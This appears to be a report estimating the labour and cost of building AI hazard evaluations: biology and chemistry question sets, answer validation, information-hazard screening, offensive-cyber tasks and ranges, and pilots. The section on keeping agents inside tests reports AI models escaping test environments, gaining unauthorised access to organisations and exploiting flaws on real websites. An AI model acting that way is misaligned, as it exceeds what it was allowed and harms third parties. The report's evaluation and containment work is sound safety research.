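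The same rate is manageable for short prompts. At an assumed five minutes each, 7,000 candidates would take about 583 hours, or 3.6 person-months. That is 35 minutes per surviving prompt, excluding filtering time.

### Reported time and pay

Few projects report how long each item took to write, and the published times are mostly for simpler work. Physicians writing short reference answers for *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, took two to three minutes per answer. They received 20 taka for each answer, and validators received 5 taka per rating. The physicians were answering other people's questions in a field they practised, so writing an original troubleshooting item probably takes much longer.

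*MRMR* (2025), a test of finding relevant documents across many academic subjects, reports that each question took ten minutes to annotate and four to validate, with base pay of $7 an hour. Each annotator worked on about 50 existing questions, which comes to a little over eight hours. At the recommended maximum of ten questions a day, one person's share would take five working days, but annotation and validation took three months. Part-time contributors and repeated rounds of checking could explain much of the difference, and a hazard evaluation would have both.

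Specialists who write original questions cost more. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) reports paying its question writers $50 an hour at first, and later a fee for each accepted question, which always worked out to at least $50 an hour. These rates are at least two years old and are for questions about published biology papers.

Paying only for accepted items makes the author bear the cost of rejection. *Soohak* also paid contributors only after their questions had passed its checks. If a draft takes three hours and 60% of drafts survive, a fee of $150 per accepted item gives the author an average of $30 an hour. An average of $50 an hour would require a fee of $250. A specialist who can't predict what the reviewers will reject may reasonably prefer an hourly contract.

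The three-hour figure is an assumption, but the yeast example makes it plausible. Choosing the problem might take half an hour, the searches and second draft an hour, the rubric another hour, and the final corrections half an hour. An author who also had to prepare a data file or find a photograph of a failed experiment would need longer.

An item's difficulty is only indirect evidence of how long it took to write. For *FrontierScience* (2026), 45 scientists wrote research problems meant to take at least three to five hours to solve. An author who already knows the answer from a recent project may write such a problem in less time, but a validator who solves it from scratch needs at least that long, so validation may take longer than writing.

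### Chemistry

Developers often report chemical and biological risk together, but the chemistry questions need different writers. Public chemistry questions also cover less of the threat than biology questions do. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy has only about a third as many questions on chemistry as on biology. Laurent and colleagues mention two other public sets. ChemBench tests general chemical ability, and RxnBench tests whether models understand reactions described in the scientific literature. *FrontierScience* also includes chemistry problems. These three sets measure scientific skill and do not follow the steps of a chemical attack, so a high score gives little indication of which obstacles a model could remove for an attacker.

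*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) is one of the few reports to draw a separate conclusion about chemistry. It found that mid-2025 models might need stronger safeguards specific to chemistry. It also warns that multiple-choice questions represent real threats poorly, because an attacker has no list of options to choose from. This weakens any conclusion about chemical weapons based on multiple-choice scores.

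It is hard to separate out the chemical evidence behind the classifications in developers' 2026 system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. According to *BioTIER*, OpenAI kept GPT-5.5 at its "High" level for a combined biological and chemical domain, and Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below a critical level that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, *BioTIER* describes safeguards against helping people with basic technical training to make known biological weapons, and a higher threshold for novel ones. A combined rating does not show, on its own, how much chemical testing it rests on.

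*BioTIER* leaves chemistry to future work and suggests that its division into risk groups might also suit chemical and radiological hazards. The method might transfer, but chemistry questions would need mostly different authors, because the 15 specialists came from virology, microbiology, biosecurity and related fields. The expertise needed overlaps somewhat, since the benchmark covers toxins, including small molecules that a chemist may understand better than a virologist.

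An organic chemist can catch an ambiguity in a chemistry question that a microbiologist might well miss. A harmless example is a question about why a student's aspirin, made in a teaching laboratory, melts several degrees below the textbook temperature. The obvious answer is that it contains leftover starting material, but a chemist who purifies solids every week would first ask how long the crystals had dried, because traces of solvent also lower the melting point. The question writer therefore has to state the drying time or accept both explanations.

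Chemists also specialise. The scientists who wrote the chemistry questions in *FrontierScience* worked in fields that included organic, physical, materials and computational chemistry, catalysis, and photochemistry. An organic chemist can judge whether a small-scale synthesis is realistic, but questions about larger-scale production may need a process chemist or chemical engineer, and questions about effects on the body may need a toxicologist. A team with a biology panel would therefore have to recruit several new authors and validators to add chemistry.

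## Checking answers and screening out dangerous content

A drafted item needs two checks before anyone uses it. A validator decides whether the answer is right and whether the question has only one reasonable reading. A reviewer decides whether the item would help an attacker who obtained it. Both jobs need specialists, sometimes different ones, because a virologist who can judge a troubleshooting answer may have little idea which facts an attacker already has, while a biosecurity analyst who knows that may be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

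Changing a question to pass one check can make it fail the other. Suppose a question asks why a culture died overnight, and the reviewer removes the organism's name. If the answer depended on the temperature that organism tolerates, several answers are now defensible and the question has to go back to a validator. The validator may ask for more detail, and the reviewer then has to read the question again. A schedule that allows only one pass for each check is likely to be too short.

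### About 10,700 checks for one question set

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option questions that also covers cyber security, cost more than $200,000. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, describes a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners.

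At least two experts from different organisations checked the quality of every question. Experts also flagged questions they thought sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Most concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged how sensitive each question in those subjects was. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with US export controls.

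The version Li and colleagues published at a conference later in 2024 has 3,668 questions, including 1,681 on biology or chemistry. Applying the team's rules to those counts gives the minimum number of separate checks.

| Check | Questions (reported) | Experts per question (reported) | Checks (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, all subjects | 3,668 | At least 2 | 7,336 |
| Sensitivity, biology and chemistry | 1,681 | 2 | 3,362 |
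| Total | | | 10,698 |

The longer version would have needed 8,314 quality checks. At least 978 of these would have been on the 489 questions missing from the conference version, if experts had checked those questions before they were removed.

A total of $200,000 works out to about $50 a question ($48 for the longer version and $55 for the shorter one). The $200,000 probably understates the labour. At $50 an hour, the minimum rate that one project paid its biology question writers, it buys 4,000 hours, or 25 person-months. If each check took ten minutes, checking would use 1,783 of those hours and leave about 36 minutes to write each question. At 20 minutes a check, only seven minutes would remain to write each question, with nothing left for lawyers, coordination or rejected drafts.

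The budget may not include all of the work, because academics on a university salary can write and check questions without charging the project. The "over $200K" figure is also a lower bound. A commissioner who has to pay everyone would probably pay more, especially for questions harder than WMDP's. A question that takes three hours to write at $50 an hour costs $150 before validation.

### A fault that two experts can miss

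A question with a correct answer can still fail to measure knowledge if the wording of the options gives the answer away. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous biology from models' training data, reports a test in which three models were given only the four options for each WMDP biology question. All three picked the right answer for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. The remaining 868 became a stricter version of the question set.

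Three models guessing independently and at random would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 of the 1,273. Models share biases, such as preferring the longest option, so their lucky guesses will sometimes coincide, and a few of the 405 questions may be sound. But such guesses can't explain most of the gap between 20 and 405.

Validators probably overlook this fault because they read the question before the options and judge the biology. A model can test for it in minutes, so it makes sense to do this before paying anyone to check answers. Finding the fault after publication raises the cost of each usable question. If the biology questions cost the same $55 as the rest, the 868 that passed the stricter test effectively cost about $80 each.

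### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Wrong answers are harder to find than options that give the answer away, because someone has to solve the problem. For the general academic benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they need not fully verify an answer's reasoning if doing so would take more than five minutes. One five-minute review of each of the benchmark's 2,500 questions would take 208 hours, or 1.3 person-months, whereas two validators spending an hour each on every question would take 5,000 hours, or 31 person-months.

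In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology answers in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used human review and AI analysis to compare the answers with published literature, and judged about 29% incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse said this was because experts had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its vetting.

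Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the benchmark's answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, when they counted an answer as disputed if even one reviewer disagreed. They argued that such questions need several reviewers because one may know of evidence that the others have missed.

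Their argument has some force for hazard evaluations. An item drawn from unpublished laboratory experience can be right even when the literature doesn't cover it or contradicts it, so an audit based on the literature will reject some good items. But the developers' own figure is not reassuring, because it leaves nearly one answer in five in dispute in the subjects closest to biological and chemical hazards, even after the benchmark had passed its original review.

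Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later reviewed all 2,500 questions for *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were repaired or left uncertain had wrong answers. The team accepted a question at the first stage only if its wording and answer both looked sound and it carried no serious risk of ambiguity, and some repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

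The biology and medicine questions that failed this first stage are the most useful to a commissioner. More than 92% of them were clearly worded, so a validator who checked only for clarity would pass most of them, yet 38% had wrong answers. In one chemistry question, the stated molecular masses could not add up to the stated total. Anyone who did the arithmetic would have noticed the error, but someone checking only the wording could easily have missed it.

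### How faulty answers distort a safety decision

When Zhai and colleagues retested eight models on the corrected benchmark, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. On questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, it rose by 30 to 40 points. The original errors had made the models look less capable than they were.

Errors in the answer key can lower a model's score and make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose 18% of the answers in a virology key are wrong, and a model knows the right answer to 90% of the questions. If its answers never match the wrong ones in the key, it will score 0.90 × 0.82, or about 74%. A developer that requires extra safeguards at 80% would then release the model without them.

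Options that give the answer away raise scores, while wrong answers in the key lower them. A question set may contain both faults, but there is no reason to expect their effects to cancel out. The effects may also differ between models, since a weak model gains from options that reveal the answer while a strong one loses most from errors in the key.

### Settling disagreements

Two validators working separately will sometimes disagree with the item's author or with each other. The project can then drop the item, ask a third specialist, or have the people involved discuss it until they agree, as *BioTIER* required.

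The table compares the labour under invented but plausible assumptions. An author takes three hours to write an item, two validators spend half an hour each checking it, and 20% of items end in dispute. A third reviewer spends an hour on each disputed item and saves half of them. A discussion takes the author and both validators half an hour each per disputed item, and saves five in six because the group can also repair the wording.

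| Rule for disputed items | Average specialist hours per draft | Survival rate | Hours per usable item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 4.0 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Third reviewer decides | 4.2 | 90% | 4.7 |
| Discussion and repair | 4.3 | 97% | 4.4 |

Discarding disputed items takes the most expert time, because each one dropped wastes three hours of writing. The order reverses for short items. If a question takes ten minutes to write and five minutes for each validator to check, while disputes take as long as before, each usable item takes 25 minutes with discarding, 36 with a third reviewer and 39 with discussion. A project with thousands of short prompts can sensibly drop anything contested, but one with a few hundred laboratory problems should usually try to repair contested items.

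Discarding disputed items saves calendar time. A team that needs 300 items can write 375 drafts at the start and never wait for a ruling. Under the discussion rule, 300 drafts would produce 60 disputes and 30 hours of meetings, which would take seven and a half weeks if the same three people had to attend them all and shared only four free hours a week. Several panels working in parallel would be faster, if the project could find enough people with the right experience. A third reviewer works alone and is easier to schedule, but must come from the same narrow specialism as the other two.

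Each rule also affects which items are kept. Disputes are likely to be most common on questions that depend on practical experience, so discarding every disputed item may leave a test of textbook knowledge. Majority voting carries a similar risk, because two reviewers who have never seen a particular failure can outvote the one who has. Discussion lets that reviewer explain, but a confident author may also talk a doubtful validator into agreeing.

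For each repair, Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose corrections independently, and other experts then chose one version or combined them. The 1,143 repaired questions needed at least 2,286 proposals. At an assumed half hour each, the proposals alone would have taken 7.1 person-months. Zhai and colleagues kept the 689 uncertain questions in a separate group and labelled each with the kind of expert who might resolve it. Developers of a hazard evaluation could do the same, and release the undisputed items while they look for a specialist.

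Experts can also focus on the items that look most suspicious. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, describes an audit of 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions after 21 models had attempted them. The audit covered the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and the 20 that all of them had answered correctly. Each of the panel's decisions needed at least three votes and a two-thirds majority. The panel removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision, leaving 359 for scoring.

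Three votes on each of the 40 audited questions makes 120 votes, compared with 1,140 for the full set of 380. More than half of the audited questions needed changes, but the team had picked them because they looked odd, so the rate is probably lower among the 340 questions that were not audited. The reviewers also came from the consortium that wrote the benchmark and may have known who wrote which question, so this check is weaker than WMDP's rule of using different organisations.

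### Deciding whether an item is safe to release

Screening for danger needs a different voting rule from checking answers, because a project can correct a wrong answer after publication but can't recall a dangerous question once people have copied it. Li and colleagues dropped a question as soon as one expert flagged it, and the experts applied their own views of what was risky.

The effect of screening on the survival rate depends on how cautious the reviewers are. Suppose each reviewer spots 80% of dangerous items and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a single flag removes an item. Two reviewers working independently would catch 96% of the dangerous items and lose about 10% of the harmless ones. A third would raise those figures to 99% and 14%. Reviewers with similar training will share some blind spots, so extra reviewers probably help less than they do in this calculation.

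WMDP reduced the problem by avoiding the most dangerous knowledge and asking instead about precursors to it, neighbouring subjects or single components. The project also consulted outside biosecurity experts on which areas of biology it could cover. It still withheld 122 biology questions found to contain sensitive information, about one for every ten biology questions in the conference version.

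The withheld questions were still useful as a private test. Li and colleagues gave them to two models before and after applying a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Both times, accuracy was similar to accuracy on the public questions, so they concluded that the public set was a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. If that held generally, commissioners could save much of the expense of private questions. But the results come from multiple-choice questions and two small models of that period, so they are limited evidence of whether a harmless proxy can replace a sensitive laboratory problem or an agent task today.

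Without a shared standard, reviewers have to argue about what to withhold. SecureBio, which tests models for developers before release, checks whether the material falls within the part of *BioTIER* that models should refuse, consults people from universities, civil society and government, or does both. With an existing list, reviewers can settle routine cases quickly and consult others only on the difficult ones.

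Export-control review is a legal check, so an item that biologists consider harmless can still fail it. The lawyers for WMDP considered both the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items and related technical data, and the US Export Administration Regulations, which cover many commercial goods and technologies, including some with military uses. SecureBio also takes legal advice on export controls.

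Export controls can apply well before publication. Under US law, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. A project with validators in several countries should therefore ask its lawyers before it circulates sensitive drafts. The project then can't finish until the final wording has had a second review, which hiring more biologists won't speed up.

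### Storing and sharing private items

Some items are too dangerous to publish, and others would lose their value if developers could train on them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) set out a scheme that the industry body had developed with experts and its member companies:

| Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, main results, and an example question with hazardous details removed |
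| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models and detailed methods |
| Developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need it for a decision | Private question sets and specific weaknesses in a model |

Under the scheme, some of these decisions depend on the results. A team might plan to publish its task examples and the names of the models it tested, then find that one model has a weakness attackers could exploit. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping such a finding private until the developer has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. The information-hazard reviewers therefore have to be available again after testing, when their contracts may have ended.

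SecureBio puts a canary string, a unique marker text, in its evaluations and checks whether tasks have leaked onto public sites. It bars companies from training on any part of an evaluation. In private evaluations for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores so that the company cannot work on particular tasks.

It also keeps a holdout set of tasks that it shares with nobody outside the organisation. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout, someone may have trained it on the shared ones. The holdout tasks need the same writing and validation as the rest. Suppose a project has 300 equally difficult questions and holds back 60. For a model that answers about 70% correctly, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between the two groups. A holdout of this size would therefore reveal only a large leak, and a commissioner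 who wants to detect a smaller one has to pay for more questions.

Access rules also limit who can check the answers. If the items contain classified information, every validator needs clearance, which can add months to the schedule. A project may also choose, for good reason, to show its most sensitive items to only a few people, none of whom may have worked with the organism in question.

Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. A private set doesn't get this outside checking, and a developer who sees only an overall score cannot tell if the answer key is wrong for a particular question. Validators of private items therefore need to solve each problem in full before its first use, and the project should set aside some of their time to investigate surprising results later.

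## Building offensive-cyber tasks and ranges

A program can mark most offensive-cyber tasks, so nobody has to choose between two plausible answers, as validators of biology questions often must. But someone must first build a working system with a real vulnerability. Most of the labour is therefore engineering: installing old software, connecting servers, writing tests and diagnosing failures in setups that used to work.

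### From a public flaw to a finished task

The first step is to choose a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists publicly known ones, each with a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 of them into tasks in which an agent attacks a web application. It includes only critical vulnerabilities, published over about six weeks in 2024, in free, open-source web applications that did not depend on a particular platform. These criteria save labour and make the results reproducible, because the builder can download the software, read its code and run it without buying a licence.

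The builder then recreates the affected system, with the faulty version of the software, a database, invented records and user accounts. Each part usually runs in a container, a sealed package of software that behaves the same way on any computer. Of the 40 CVE-Bench applications, 24 had both a login page and a separate database.

Next, the builder has to reproduce the flaw by writing a working attack, which proves that the task is possible. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) used public "bug bounty" reports, for which organisations had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. The reports often left out steps, and turning one into a script that ran reliably in the agent's environment took further work. For some CVE-Bench flaws, nobody had published a demonstration, so Zhu's team worked from the description and any available fix.

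The fourth step is to add an automatic check for whether the attack succeeded, and the fifth is to run the same attack against a version with the flaw patched. If the check still reports success, it is measuring something other than whether the attack exploited the flaw. Zhang's team wrote a patch whenever the original report didn't include one.

The BountyBench team wrote six pieces of software for a single flaw in Lunary, a platform for developing AI applications. The flaw was a missing permission check that let one customer delete another's project. The six pieces were scripts to start the application and fill its database, a demonstration attack, a program to check whether the project had been deleted, a patch, tests that login and registration still worked, and health checks on the server and its data. By comparison, a biology question needs only an answer and perhaps a rubric. A fault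 in any of the six pieces can spoil the task.

The last step is to run everything repeatedly, because a check may pass or fail at random if, for example, a server is slow to start. Zhang's team ran each of its health checks and code tests several times and repaired or removed the unstable ones. A few repeats reliably catch only the most unstable checks. If a check gives the wrong result one time in 20, ten runs have a 40% chance of revealing the fault, and 45 runs have a 90% chance. Computers can do the repeats overnight, but an engineer has to diagnose each failure. Zhang's team also reviewed one another's code at every step and read the agents' runs by hand.

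### Five to 24 hours for one flaw

Zhu and colleagues give the clearest labour figure. They typically took 5 to 24 person-hours to set up one application and reproduce its flaw. For 40 tasks, that is 200 to 960 person-hours, or 1.3 to 6 person-months.

The figure covers the second and third steps. It leaves out writing the automatic checks, and probably the time spent on flaws the team dropped because it could not reproduce them. Those failures could add many hours. If the team spent 14.5 hours, the middle of the range, on each of the 40 successful tasks, and ten hours on each of another 20 flaws it gave up on, the total would rise from 580 hours to 780. Each usable task would then have taken an average of 19.5 hours.

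BountyBench has 25 software systems and 40 flaws. Each flaw provides three tasks (finding, exploiting and repairing it), which makes 120 tasks in total. Zhang and colleagues call adding bounties "heavily labor-intensive" and say that adding systems and tasks took "up to tens of hours each", which is too vague to give a total directly. If each of the 25 systems and 40 flaws took 20 hours on average, the project would have used 1,300 hours, or 8.1 person-months. Spread over the paper's 33 authors, that is about 39 hours each.

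Reusing one flaw for three tasks saves work because all three use the same system, attack and patch. On the same assumption, each task took about 11 hours. But the 120 tasks cover only 40 flaws, so they test an agent's range less well than 120 separate flaws would. Only the finding and exploiting tasks measure offence directly, which leaves 80 for a hazard evaluation.

| Evaluation | Finished size (reported) | Labour or time (reported) | Person-months |
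|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (Zhu and colleagues) | 40 tasks | 5–24 person-hours per task for set-up and reproduction | 1.3–6 (derived) |
| BountyBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 25 systems, 40 flaws, 120 tasks | Up to tens of hours per system or task | About 8, at an assumed 20 hours per system and per flaw |

The nearly fivefold spread in CVE-Bench makes scheduling difficult, because a builder may be well into the work before discovering that a flaw will take 24 hours. A project can limit the lost time by abandoning any flaw that the builder has not reproduced after, say, two working days. The finished set would then lean towards flaws that are easy to reproduce, which may also be the easiest for agents to exploit.

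### When the check accepts the wrong thing

An automatic check removes the need for a panel of graders, but it can be wrong in ways its builder did not foresee. CVE-Bench counts an attack as successful if it achieves any of eight outcomes, such as making a website unavailable or reading a protected database table. In one test on a payroll application, an agent overlooked the flaw the team had reproduced and exploited an easier one elsewhere. This is a fair result for measuring danger, since a real attacker would not care which flaw worked. But it makes the task easier than its designers intended, and the hours spent reproducing the original flaw contributed little to that score.

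A later audit, reported in *CyberEvolver* (2026), found a more serious fault. One kind of CVE-Bench task required the agent to make the application contact another server, but an agent could pass by contacting that server directly. The reference attack worked, so a reviewer who tested only that attack would have missed the fault.

BountyBench's method for the finding tasks offers some protection against attacks that bypass the application altogether. The evaluation software also runs each submitted attack on repaired versions of the system, where a bypass would still work and so be detected. This requires a patch for every flaw and extra copies of the system during marking. The protection is incomplete because the software separately accepts any attack that breaks a health check, for example by deleting data.

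Checks can also be too strict. CVE-Bench gives no credit for an attack outside its eight outcomes, however damaging. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) aims to credit agents for each specific flaw. Its software first confirms that an attack had a real effect, then compares the web address under attack with the one in the answer key. This separates two flaws of the same kind in one application, but it gives no credit for a genuine flaw missing from the key. The agents found several of these, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a widely used tool for generating images and other media, and the team had to confirm them by hand. A commissioner therefore still needs some specialist time after the range is finished, and probably more as agents improve.

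### From one machine to a network

Most published tests involve only a single machine. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 test environments from 19 papers, and only two required agents to attack a network, as a cyber range does.

AgentCyberRange tests both the initial break-in and the spread through a network. Its first part has 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the team inserted the other 36. The second part has eight ranges with 156 machines in total, each simulated in a container. Six senior security experts, all with more than five years' experience, helped build AgentCyberRange. The paper does not report their hours or how long the project took.

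CVE-Bench's figure of 5 to 24 hours per flaw allows a rough estimate for the first part. At that rate, 110 flaws would take 550 to 2,640 hours, or 3.4 to 16.5 person-months. Six people working full time would need two to 11 weeks. The lower half of that range seems more likely for the public and inserted flaws, because each application contains an average of seven of them and the team had to install it only once. Discovering 18 unknown flaws is closer to research, and CVE-Bench doesn't indicate how long that takes.

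Building the ranges would take additional labour, and the number of machines is a poor guide to how much. Only 43 of the 156 machines lie on the intended route of attack. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, which need working software but no reproduced flaw. The machines on the route depend on one another, because a password found on one may give access to the next. If an engineer changes one machine, someone has to retest every later step.

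The chance of a fault also grows with the number of machines on the route. In five of the eight ranges, the route has six machines. If each one independently worked correctly in 95% of runs, the whole route would be open in only 74% of them, and an agent could fail because the range was broken. Some of the ranges add components such as antivirus software, machines that restart during the test, and a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Each addition makes the range more like a real company's network, but engineers also have to test it in combination with the rest.

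The undisclosed flaws added time spent waiting for software developers to respond, which extra engineers on the range could not have shortened. Liu, Dai and colleagues reported each flaw to the software's developers and used it only after a responsible disclosure process. In some cases they waited for the developers to repair it. They don't say how long this took, but Zhang and colleagues describe similar correspondence between bug hunters and organisations as lasting weeks to months.

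*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the traditional method of building a range, in which experts script the network, services and attack scenarios by hand, as time-consuming and costly. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which fits that description. But without a team size for Zero Energy or hours for AgentCyberRange, anyone budgeting for a full range has to assume the number of person-months.

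### Ready-made material and leaked solutions

Security competitions produce new challenges with solutions every year, which gives cyber evaluations a source of material that biology evaluations lack. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a version of Cybench, a widely used test, that has 39 challenges from four competitions. Seven of the 18 test environments in Happe and Cito's review reused competition tasks.

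Reusing existing competition challenges saves a lot of expert time. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that setting up an existing challenge by hand takes an expert up to an hour, and it also describes a way to automate the job. Even by hand, 39 challenges would take at most 39 hours at that rate, compared with 200 to 960 hours for CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. However, competition challenges are less like real attacks, because each has a clear target and a designed solution. Some of the largest competition platforms also run only in the cloud and don't publish the instructions for building their challenges, so an evaluator can't run a local copy.

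The main disadvantage of public material is that a model may already have seen the solution. *CWE-bench* (2026) raises this objection to tests based directly on CVEs, whose fixes may be in the model's training data. A high score could then reflect memory. It would still be some evidence of danger, because a model that remembers how to attack software still in use can help an attacker, but it would be little evidence of how the model handles a flaw that nobody has described.

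Builders can reduce the chance that a model has seen a flaw in training in three ways. They can choose recent flaws, as Zhang's team did for BountyBench, where 85% of the flaws became public in 2024 or 2025. Once developers train models on later data, however, builders have to start again with newer flaws. They can also insert flaws into real software, as CWE-bench does for all 250 of its tasks, but someone has to make each flaw look natural and confirm that it works. Or they can use undisclosed flaws and wait for the software's developers to respond. Publishing the tasks weakens all three methods. Liu, Dai and colleagues released their complete dataset, so future models may train even on the flaws that the team invented.

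People who can build single-machine tasks are probably easier to find than virologists with recent experience of a particular method. Much of the work is ordinary software engineering, and university groups built both CVE-Bench (with contributions from CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute) and BountyBench. Realistic networks, however, need people who know how companies arrange their systems and how intruders move through them, and Ghanem suspects that such people are busy defending real networks. A project might therefore staff its first 40 tasks quickly and still wait for the two or three people who can design a convincing range.

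### Keeping the agent inside the test

An agent with attack tools can do damage during a test if it gets out of the test environment or if someone leaves a connection open, a risk that doesn't arise when a model answers a biology question. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

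Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The search had missed some runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious.

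Two of the cases involved mistakes that a builder could make on any range. In one, the invented target company had the same name as a real website. In the other, the agent could not reach its intended target, so it looked for alternatives online and scanned roughly 9,000 of them. Unlike a broken biology question, which only distorts a score, a broken cyber task can lead an agent to attack somebody else. Stability testing began as quality control but is now also a safety measure.

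Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- run cyber evaluations without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment first, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each challenge is solvable;
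- tell the model which targets and actions are allowed;
- monitor every run as it happens, and stop any that goes outside those limits.

Several of these jobs recur with every model. If they took an engineer one eight-hour day before each test, an institute that tested 20 models a year would spend 160 hours on them, or one person-month, every year while the range stayed in use. Building the monitoring software would take additional work, and someone has to be available to respond to its alerts.

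Cutting a range off from the internet also makes more work for its builder. AgentCyberRange, for example, lets agents install additional tools during a test. If it had no internet connection, the builder would have to provide a local store of software and keep it up to date. The range may also be less realistic, because human attackers use the internet constantly. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the tests behind its August 2026 disclosure. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), such access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of the 43 runs.

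Models have also caused problems on real websites outside tests of this kind. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real site, worked around restrictions on data and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less severe than in the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. An evaluation that relies on the live web may therefore need rebuilding even if it has never caused an incident.

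A containment failure can delay projects that had no part in it. After the July and August incidents, Anthropic paused all external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models until the new practices were in place, so even a partner with a finished, properly sealed range would have had to wait.

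## Piloting items on experts, lay people and red-teamers

In a pilot, people attempt the items, whereas validators only read them and the builders of a cyber task check it by running a reference attack. The participants may be specialists who should be able to solve the items, beginners who resemble the imagined attacker, or red-teamers. Recruiting and supervising them and marking their work can take more labour than writing the items did.

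### What a pilot has to establish

A specialist who grows yeast every week should be able to solve the yeast question described earlier, in which light readings level off while the cell count keeps rising. If the threat model concerns beginners, a beginner should struggle with it. Someone with only a search engine should not find the answer in ten minutes. Two specialists who grade the same answer should give it similar scores.

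A small pilot can check all of this with fairly little labour. Suppose a team tries 30 items on three specialists and on three beginners with a search engine. At half an hour each, the 180 attempts take 90 hours. If two specialists then mark every answer, at five minutes per answer, marking takes another 30 hours, and the whole pilot takes three-quarters of a person-month.

Pilot results can be hard to interpret because specialists often fail good questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, a score of 33% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of 200 questions about routine laboratory work, beats the median expert, even though the experts answered only questions matched to their expertise. If each specialist has a one-in-three chance of solving a sound item, a team that drops every item that three specialists fail will lose about 30% of its sound items. The team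 could instead show the specialists the answer afterwards. The item is probably just hard if they accept the answer, but the answer may be wrong if they dispute it.

Testing whether a search engine readily gives the answer can take even longer. Ackerman and colleagues recorded why each prompt in the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark was difficult to answer with ordinary search tools. The information might not be online, it might need further analysis, the search might give an inaccurate answer, or finding everything might take a long time, possibly several hours. Someone has to do the full search to confirm that last reason. At two hours per prompt, one person would need 12.6 person-months to try all 1,010, so a team with a large question set will probably have to test a sample.

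### Expert baselines

The baseline for ABC-Bench comes from 34 scored attempts: 12 at designing DNA fragments, 13 at the benchmark's most sensitive task, and nine at programming a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues excluded two more attempts because they were incomplete. The reported total of 175 hours presumably includes those two, since 34 attempts at the five-hour limit would take only 170 hours. On that assumption, attempts averaged 4.9 hours, and the fee of $200 a task works out to about $41 an hour and roughly $7,000 in total. One person could attempt several tasks, so the team needed between 13 and 36 people.

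The 175 hours do not include the time staff spent checking and correcting submissions. Staff had told baseliners not to use AI, and checked for it by looking at screenshots from the freelance site and comparing submissions with model-written answers. They also corrected trivial coding errors, such as wrong indentation, before scoring.

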